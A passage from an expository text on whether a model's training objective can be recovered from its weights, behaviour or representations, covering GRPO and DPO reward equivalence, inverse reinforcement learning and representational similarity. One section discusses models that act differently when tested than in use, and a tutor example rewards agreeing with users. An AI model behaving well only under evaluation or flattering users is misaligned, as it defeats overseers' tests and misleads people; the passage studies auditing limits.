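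If rounding makes the two rewards lead to slightly different weights for every seed, an auditor with unlimited computing power could rerun training with each reward and every possible seed, and see which run reproduces the weights exactly. Nobody could do this in practice without already knowing the seed and the data, so the objectives would be computationally indistinguishable but no longer exactly so. Even this test fails for the example of 7, 3, 3, 7 if the program adds no constant, because these rewards are 4 times the originals plus 3, and multiplying by 4 causes no rounding in binary arithmetic.

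### Rewards that give the same preferences

Human judges usually compare answers instead of scoring them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers and the judges' choices. It assumes that judges act as if they had a hidden reward function r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

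1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Judges' choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are 2 and 1, judges choose the better answer 73% of the time, and they do the same if the rewards are 102 and 101. The DPO paper therefore calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. Researchers could simulate judges with the rewards r and r + f, using the same random numbers for both. The judges would make the same choices, so training would use the same data and end with the same weights.

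Equivalent reward functions also have the same best policy. DPO balances reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives answer y the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by e^(f(x)/β) for every answer. Z(x) grows by the same factor, so nothing changes.

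The DPO paper proves that each equivalence class contains exactly one reward function of the form β log(π/π_ref). Researchers can therefore calculate an implicit reward from a trained model and its reference model. But this choice of form determines f(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and judges with any other f(x) would have made the same comparisons.

This class is smaller than GRPO's because it doesn't allow rescaling. If the rewards of 2 and 1 become 8 and 4, judges choose the better answer 98% of the time instead of 73%. Whether two objectives are equivalent therefore depends on the training method as well as the rewards.

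### Why a shared best solution is not enough

Two objectives with the same best policy can still produce different weights, because training may take a different route under each and usually stops before it reaches that policy. For example, a simple form of reinforcement learning samples one answer and multiplies its reward by the slope of its log probability. Suppose a model with a single weight chooses answer A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the slopes are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

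| Rewards for A and B | Update if the model samples A | Update if it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 |

Choosing A is best in both cases, and the average update is the same. But the individual updates differ so much that real runs would soon diverge. The DPO paper warns that such an offset can make some reinforcement learning algorithms unstable, although it doesn't change the best policy. Potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing which policies are best, can also change the updates.

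GRPO has a variant that aims at the same best answers but weights questions differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and proposes omitting the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe this normalization as a dial that controls where learning happens and how strongly. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. In a large group with rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update pushes up p itself. With the division, it pushes up 2 arcsin(√p), whose slope with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This slope is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99, so a small gain in p counts about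 five times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5, whereas the two gains would count equally without the division.

Both functions are highest when p = 1, so a model that answered every question correctly would be ideal under either. If a model has to give up some accuracy on one question to improve on another, the result could depend on which function is used to train it. Liu and colleagues ran their own method and GRPO without the division five times each on a task that rewarded correct use of software tools and correct formatting. Although a perfect answer was the same for both methods, theirs converged to high scores on both rewards, while GRPO without the division failed to converge on the formatting reward.

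Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a popular library for training language models, warns that leaving out the division makes the size of the updates depend directly on the raw rewards. Under plain gradient descent, a developer who multiplied every reward by 4 could compensate with a step size four times smaller, but no single step size would work if the factor were 4 for algebra and 0.01 for geometry.

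### Rewards that agree only on what training sampled

Suppose two developers train a mathematics tutor with GRPO. One rewards true answers, and the other rewards answers that agree with the user's belief. In training, the users are always right. When a user who believes that 17 × 6 is 102 asks for the product, the tutor's four answers are 102, 96, 112 and 102. Both developers give rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1. If the rewards match like this throughout training, the two tutors have identical weights.

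After training, a user who believes that 17 × 6 is 96 asks the same question. If the tutor gave the same four answers, the reward for truth would again be 1, 0, 0, 1, but the reward for agreement would be 0, 1, 0, 0. Further training on these answers would make 102 more likely with the truth reward and less likely with the agreement reward. But training has ended, so both tutors respond to this user in the same way. As with the cow recogniser, the objective alone doesn't determine their response.

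Two rewards can produce identical weights even if they disagree on some answers. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass through the questions would produce about 9.2 million answers. Suppose that two rewards disagree on one answer in ten million throughout training. For about 40% of seeds, the pass would include none of these answers, and the two runs would end with identical weights. The distributions of final weights can differ only because of the other 60% of seeds, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is at most 0.6. By the formula (1 − TV)/2, even the best auditor would be wrong at least 20% of the time. In general, if the rewards disagree on a fraction q of answers and training samples n of them independently, TV is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

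Researchers have had a similar dispute about training data. *Machine unlearning* aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained network. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that training with and without an example can sometimes produce the same weights, and concluded that unlearning can't be defined by the weights alone. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replied that realistic datasets are extremely unlikely to contain data that could substitute for the missing example, and that statistical tests could expose such data. This reply is weaker when applied to objectives, because rescaled rewards give the same updates on any data, and the tutor's two rewards agree on ordinary data as long as the users know their arithmetic.

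The table compares three ways to change a reward function.

| Change to the reward | GRPO updates | GRPO updates without the division | Judges' choices | Can it change which answer is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every answer to a prompt | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Multiply every answer to a prompt by 4 | Same | Four times larger | More consistent | No |
| Change only answers that never appear in training | Same | Same | Same | Yes |

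Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 4 and adding 3 never changes which of two answers has the higher reward, even if neither answer has ever been sampled. The developer might have used larger rewards to mark algebra as more important than geometry, but that difference in scale has no effect on GRPO training. By contrast, the rewards for truth and agreement favour different answers when a user is mistaken, which reflects a real difference in what the developers wanted.

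An auditor can't tell from the weights which of these situations they are in. Even a complete replay like the one Donaghy and colleagues made possible would succeed whichever of the tutor's two rewards the developer declared. Someone who has both reward functions can score new answers with each and find where the scores differ. A developer can then add such cases to the training data, for example by including users who make mistakes. The two rewards would no longer be training-equivalent, and the tutors' weights could differ.

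## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Often the only evidence about a system is its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy, or a record of its actions, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

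The reward function that best explains a system's behaviour may not be the one that trained it. If a drone was rewarded for landing beside cows but lands in empty meadows on all farms outside its training, a reward for landing on grass explains its behaviour better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore gives more direct evidence about the learned goal than about the training objective.

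### Rewards that explain the same actions

If the reward is always zero, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly, but the observed actions don't rule them out. Ng and Russell addressed the problem by looking for a reward function that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. This rule selects a reward function but isn't evidence that the selected function is right.

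Behaviour can rule out a zero reward if we assume, as many models do, that the agent also values variety in its actions, measured by their entropy. With a zero reward, or any other constant reward, such an agent would care only about variety and would choose all its actions equally often. A drone that flies to the paddock nine times out of ten therefore can't be this kind of agent with a constant reward. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has given people the false impression that rewards can never be identified.

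Potential-based shaping is harder to exclude. For example, suppose a drone moves between a barn, a gate and a paddock. At the barn, it can stay or fly to the gate. At the gate, it can fly back or land in the paddock. Landing earns a reward of 1 and ends the flight, and no other action earns anything. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, γ = 0.9.

To shape the reward, choose any number Φ for each place, with 0 for the place where flights end. Then add γΦ(next place) − Φ(present place) to the reward for each move. With Φ = 2 at the barn and Φ = 5 at the gate, the rewards are:

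| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the barn | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| Barn to gate | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Gate to barn | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |
| Gate to paddock | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

Someone who read only the last column might think that the developer liked the gate and disliked landings. But the drone's best policy hasn't changed, as the discounted totals for flights from the barn show:

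| Flight | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the barn for ever | 0 | −2 |
| Fly between barn and gate for ever | 0 | −2 |
| Fly to the gate, then land in the paddock | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Every total has fallen by exactly 2, the value of Φ at the barn. Over a flight through places s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

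The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That term depends on where the drone starts but not on what it does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the best policy. They also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter the best policy in some environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that if learners keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, one with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards whose estimates started higher by the shaping potential Φ. With many ways of choosing actions,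 the two also behave identically throughout learning.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) presents a general framework for such cases. It treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to all the evidence R would produce with unlimited data. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these classes form the invariance partition of f. They are the equivalence classes of identifiability theory, with reward functions as the hypotheses.

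A second function, g, describes what someone wants to calculate from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For example, let f be the drone's best policy on the training farm. If g is also the best policy on that farm, it makes no difference whether IRL returns a reward for cows or for grass. But the choice matters if g is the best policy on the farm with cows on the beach, because the two rewards have different best policies there.

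Skalse and colleagues worked out the classes for many kinds of data. Here are four of them.

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| A policy that is optimal apart from a standard kind of noise | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average |
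| Noisy choices between complete histories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy choices between pieces of histories | Changes to moves that are impossible |

Noise makes the judges' choices more informative, because judges make fewer mistakes when the rewards are further apart. Judges who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose they always rank a landing in the paddock above one on the road, and the road above the pond. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 6 and 0. The drone must choose between a certain landing on the road and an attempt that ends in the paddock half the time and in the pond the other half. The attempt is worth 5 on average, which is better than 4 but worse than 6. But real judges don't follow the assumed noise exactly, and the result in the table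 depends heavily on what form the noise is assumed to take.

Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used only to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. It becomes serious when the environment changes, because rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*).

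Even a small change in the environment can make rewards that produced the same behaviour call for different behaviour. Suppose the wind carries a landing drone to the north or south half of a paddock with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both halves has the same average as 1 + x in the north and 1 − x in the south, so x can't be inferred from the drone's policy. On another farm, the wind carries it north 60% of the time. The average is now 0.6(1 + x) + 0.4(1 − x), or 1 + 0.2x. If x is −10, landing is worth −1 on average and the drone should stay away. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action has even slightly different consequences in two environments, some reward function with the same averages in the first gives that action any chosen average value in the second.

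This result holds only if the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, and can be any size. If the rewards in the two halves of the paddock had to lie between 0 and 2, x could only range from −1 to 1. Landing on the second farm would then be worth between 0.8 and 1.2, and the drone should still land. An auditor who can justify limits like these can say much more about a new environment than the theorem suggests.

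### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

So far, we have assumed that the agent is good at getting reward, apart from some noise of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observed policy is p(R), and the task is to recover both R and p.

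Without further assumptions, any reward function is consistent with an agent's behaviour. If a drone always lands on grass, any reward R fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that lands on grass whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy, so more observations can't help.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and offer three odd pairs that fit any policy:

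- a planner that carries out the policy regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

Any program that produces a planner and a reward can produce the policy in one more short step, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the odd pairs, so each odd pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, you can change the true pair by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This gives the same policy from the opposite reward and adds only a few symbols.

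These proofs don't establish that simplicity favours the wrong answer. That would require the true pair to be clearly longer than the odd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that human biases are complicated, that people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from actions. But a person's policy is complicated too, and the true pair might be the shortest way to describe it. For a chess program that searches ahead for winning positions, the shortest description of its moves may well be "search ahead, and prefer to win". The odd pairs would then have to contain that description and add something to it. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a pair 20 digits longer is about a million times less probable.

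The conjecture is more convincing for people. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much that person will pay for chocolate. Most of us would call this a bias, but we would call paying more for better-tasting chocolate a preference. A record of purchases shows the effects of both, and the true pair has to separate them. If no short rule can do so from the purchases alone, the true pair must contain extra information and will be longer than the odd pairs.

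The reversed sign remains a problem even for the chess program, since "maximize R" and "minimize −R" are about equally long. Both pairs of planner and reward predict the same action in every situation, so an auditor who only wants to know where a drone will land can ignore the difference. But choosing the wrong pair would be disastrous for someone who took the reward out and gave it to a more capable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about this second use because they were thinking of AI systems that learn what people want and then act on it.

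They conclude that inferring preferences takes assumptions that don't come from observation, and that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Most IRL methods assume that the agent is close to optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this isn't exactly true of humans. For instance, the usual models discount rewards by the same factor for each day of delay, but behavioural research suggests that people discount differently. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

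### Several environments or discount factors

If the observer does know how the agent plans, the right observations can narrow the reward down almost completely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximize reward plus λ times the entropy of their actions. For an agent with policy π, they proved that the possible rewards for action a in state s are exactly

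f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where v can be any function of the state. The observer can calculate the first term from the agent's behaviour. The rest has the form of shaping, with Φ = −v. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free, one for each state.

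Shaping depends on the discount factor, so a second agent with a different one can expose it. In the example of the barn and the gate, the shaped rewards lead to the same policy as the originals when γ is 0.9. For a drone with γ = 0.5, landing in the paddock is still best under the original rewards, with a total of 0.5. Under the shaped rewards, landing also has a total of 2.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5, but each round trip between barn and gate earns 2.5 + 0.5 × (−3.2) = 0.9. Repeated for ever, the round trips are worth 1.2, so the drone would never land.

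Cao and colleagues proved that two agents with the same reward are enough to determine it up to an added constant, provided that their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates this condition in a form that is easy to check. A matrix built from the two discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states must have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. If it doesn't, the reward can't be determined from the two agents.

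When only the discount factor differs, the condition concerns ways of assigning a number to each state so that, in every state, all actions lead to the same average number at the next step. The reward is identifiable if every such assignment gives all states the same number. The drone example meets this condition. At the barn, staying and leaving lead to the same number only if the barn and the gate have equal numbers. At the gate, the actions lead to the same number only if the barn and the paddock have equal numbers, so all three numbers must be equal.

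There are some rewards we can't identify from behaviour, however many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A drone that earned 5 extra points whenever it rained would fly exactly like one that didn't, on every farm and with every discount factor. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the drone can't influence the weather, but it would matter a great deal if a later model could seed clouds.

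The theorems also assume that the observer knows λ, the discount factors and the effects of each action, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Small errors can be serious because, as Rolland and colleagues warn, the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to them.

For trained networks, the hardest assumption to meet is that both agents are optimal for the same reward. A developer can arrange this by training a second drone with the same reward function on a different farm. An auditor who has only one trained drone can only move it to another farm. If the drone plans each flight afresh, its behaviour there may satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If it repeats habits learned on the old farm, it won't be optimal on the new one, and the formula will give the wrong reward.

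### Recovering rewards from language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They first trained the models by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' outputs from before and after training. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the base model's activations. They fitted it so that non-toxic outputs from the trained model scored higher than toxic outputs from the original one, and doubled the penalty when the toxic output scored higher.

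The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, though the abstract gives "up to 85%". Both did slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the real reward, so they were useful classifiers but not copies of the original reward. In a simpler test on sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]", the recovered reward identified 90% of the target sentences, but its ranking of the sentences agreed only moderately with the true one, with a correlation of 0.40 (1 would mean the same order).

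The design made toxicity easy to find. The outputs had already been sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so a reward fitted to separate them would pick up toxicity even if training had mainly rewarded something else, such as shorter answers. An auditor who doesn't know the objective can't sort the outputs this way.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, took a more cautious approach. They compared the trained and original models' continuations of the same prompts without requiring one to be toxic and the other not. Their method gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. They updated the distribution over several rounds of data and treated its shrinking volume as evidence that the ambiguity was decreasing. They also added irrelevant keywords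 to prompts to check whether the inferred reward became less certain, as it should, or more certain because it relied on a shortcut.

A shrinking volume is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Alignment Auditor* uses an approximation that treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data, like cow shape and grass in the photographs, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the data reduce the variance of their sum a hundredfold, each weight should still have a variance of about 0.5. But for a normal distribution, the approximation would give each weight a variance of about 0.02, as if the data had determined both.

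As a final check, Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train the original model again. They report that training went much as it had with the true reward, that toxicity fell by a comparable amount, and that the method also worked for a reward based on helpfulness. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, this is evidence that the two rewards belong to the same class for the purpose of training this model on prompts of this kind. The two rewards could still score text differently if neither training run produced it. The tutors trained for truth and for agreement would pass the same check if every user in the data were right.

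### What a finite test can establish

A safety test doesn't have to recover a whole reward function. It might only try to establish that a system is aligned. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about when such tests must fail. It covers any hypothesis about a model that determines how the model acts, whether the hypothesis is a reward function, a set of preferences or a list of rules, and makes three assumptions:

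1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses include models whose behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts.
3. At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can then distinguish those two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. Each factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every possible transcript has the same probability under both, however many times the test is repeated.

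The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result. If training could never produce one of the two models, a tester could dismiss it. The second assumption makes the third more plausible, because a model with a signal can respond differently to what is otherwise the same request, while a model without one can misbehave after passing a test only if it meets something the test didn't cover. The model doesn't need to understand that it is being tested, since an accidental dependence on prompt style would have the same effect.

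Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the model's observations give about which setting it is in, assuming both are equally likely. The total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). If the observations fully reveal the setting, I is 0.69 and the formula sets no limit. If testers disguise the test enough to reduce I to 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1, so an action that the model takes 1% of the time in tests could happen at most 11% of the time in use. To lower the maximum distance to 0.001, testers would have to reduce I to 0.0000005.

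## When different losses give similar representations

Someone with white-box access can try to work out which loss a network was trained with by examining its internals instead of relying on behavioural tests. They can train reference networks with several known losses and check which of them the network most resembles internally. This works only if changing the loss alters a network's internals more than changing the random seed does. It also requires a sensible measure of similarity, which comparing weights one by one does not provide.

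### Different weights, same function

The units between a network's inputs and its outputs are its hidden units. Their order within a layer doesn't affect the output, and even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Two networks could therefore do exactly the same calculation with almost none of their weights in the same place.

Many networks also allow a unit's weights to be rescaled without changing the network's output. A ReLU unit passes on its total if the total is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose the total is 3 and the outgoing weight is 1. If we double the unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weight, the total becomes 6, but the next layer still receives 3. Any positive factor works the same way.

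Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use several more changes of this kind. For example, you can add a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, or replace a unit with two copies that each have half its outgoing weights. The smallest network they describe has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The second input is 0 in the only training example, so its weight can take any value. Only the product of the other two weights matters, so one can double if the other halves.

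Researchers usually compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and looking for shared structure in their activations, using measures that ignore the order of the units.

### Same function, different activations

Activations can also differ between networks that compute the same function. The easiest place to see this is a linear network, whose units only add up their weighted inputs. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, so that the output is y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

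W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁),

so a network with the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ always gives the same output as the original.

The cow recogniser uses two features, x₁ for cow shape and x₂ for grass. In the first network, the hidden units copy the inputs, and the output is y = 5h₁ + 3h₂. Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), so that its inverse has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 10). The second network applies Q to the inputs, so its hidden activations are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 0.1x₂. Its output weights are the first network's multiplied by the inverse of Q, which gives y = 5h₁ − 20h₂.

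| Picture | Hidden activations, first network | Hidden activations, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Empty meadow | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | 3 |
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (2, 0.1) | 8 |

In the first network, the activations for the beach and the meadow are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. In the second, they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer might think the second network hardly distinguishes a cow from a field.

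It is just as easy to give two networks the same hidden activations but different outputs. If we keep the first network's hidden layer and swap its output weights, so that y = 3h₁ + 5h₂, the output depends more on grass than on cows.

Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. They compared these solutions using the representational similarity matrix, a table showing how alike the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. For most solutions, the task puts almost no constraint on this table. In one solution, the activations for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant. They also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image.

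Ordinary training may not find these solutions. The digit network started training from small weights, and before the rearrangement its similarity matrix followed the digit classes. One possible reason is that odd representations are fragile. In the linear example, suppose the weight from the grass input to the second hidden unit rises by 0.1. The first network's output for the meadow changes from 3 to 3.3, but the second network's falls from 3 to 1. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear solutions most resistant to random changes in their weights are those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. All these solutions have the same similarity matrix. Requiring resistance to input noise or good performance on new data doesn't narrow the choice in this way.

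Comparing similarity matrices is therefore more informative when something has kept the networks' activations and weights small. Braun and colleagues moved networks randomly among the solutions to two tasks. When the activations were unconstrained, the correlation between two networks' matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Among the solutions most resistant to weight changes, the correlation was constant. The solutions with the smallest weights overall also share a single matrix, but it generally differs from that of the most resistant solutions, so two networks that compute the same function can still have matrices that are only partly alike.

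### When equal outputs fix the last hidden layer

In some networks, the outputs determine the last hidden layer almost completely. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that turn an input x into M activations, f(x), in their last hidden layer. Each label y has its own list of M weights, g(y). The label's score, or logit, is f(x)·g(y), which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Its probability is

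p(y | x) = e^(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of e^(f(x)·g(y′)) over all labels y′).

Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the tokens (pieces of text) that could come next.

Suppose two of these models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every label the same probability for every input. Suppose also that both meet a diversity condition: there are M pairs of labels, A and B, for which the M differences g(A) − g(B) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the same is true of g′. Then there is a single invertible matrix that turns f(x) into f′(x) for every input. The proof is short:

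1. For any two labels A and B, the models agree on the ratio of their probabilities. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x) = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x).
2. The M pairs of labels give M equations of this kind. With the differences as the rows of two matrices D′ and D, they become D′f′(x) = Df(x).
3. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so f′(x) = D′⁻¹Df(x).

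The last hidden layer can therefore differ only by the insertion of a matrix such as Q. The condition that D has an inverse excludes a network that represents the time of day but doesn't use it. Such a network has a weight of 0 from the time to every label, so D has a column of zeros and no inverse.

M independent differences require at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 activations in its last hidden layer, so it needs at least 769 labels, and its vocabulary provides about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with only two labels can meet the condition only if its last hidden layer has a single activation.

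To test the theorem, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of one network's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two sets of activations. They gave about 2,000 sentences to four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. Across models, the last hidden layers were much more alike than the three earlier layers they tested. All four models had the same training objective, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a different objective would matter.

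The theorem limits what an auditor could learn from the last hidden layer. Two language models could train on different objectives and end with identical outputs. If both meet the diversity condition, linear probes, which use only weighted sums of activations, can read the same information from either model's last hidden layer. Any evidence of the objective in that layer would have to be in the matrix that relates the two models. The earlier layers could still differ in other ways.

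### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained networks rarely have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal outputs are enough to make representations similar. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over labels y drawn from the first model, p. Training a network with cross-entropy on labels from another model of the same kind minimises, on average, the KL divergence between them. The researchers proved that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as you like even though no matrix comes close to turning one model's last hidden layer into the other's.

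Suppose a network has six labels whose weight vectors point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, each with length ρ. The activations for each picture have length 1 and point towards the correct label. Each neighbouring label is then e^(−ρ/2) times as probable as the correct one, which is 0.22 when ρ is 3 but only 0.0001 when ρ is 18. A second network has the same labels in a different order around the circle, and each group of pictures moves with its label. As ρ grows, both networks become almost certain of the correct label, so their outputs converge. But the groups remain in different orders, and for some orders no matrix can map one network's activations onto the other's.

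In a simulation of this kind, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA never rose above 0.001. The two networks differed only in which of the wrong labels they gave the highest probability, and that hardly affects the KL divergence.

Something similar happened in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and restricted the last hidden layer to two activations so that they could draw it. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA was only 0.55, although both runs used the same objective. (The KL divergence was about 1.1, so this case is much less extreme than the simulation.)

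The loss itself can also make a large difference. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the root-mean-square distance between two models' logits is small enough, the mean CCA of their last hidden layers must be close to 1. The KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. If no label's probability falls below τ, the square of that distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, a factor of about 760 million when τ is one in a million.

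The 2026 paper tested this with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Some students were trained to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs, and others to minimise the absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's.

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Mean CCA with the teacher |
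|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

A random guess at the attribute would be right 3% of the time. Both losses are zero if the student copies the teacher's outputs exactly, so they have the same best solution. But the students didn't reach it, and the two losses produced very different representations. There were 25 students for each loss, and the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy was about one percentage point. An auditor who knew the rest of the set-up could almost always tell from the probe which loss a student had trained on.

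### Losses with the same best arrangement

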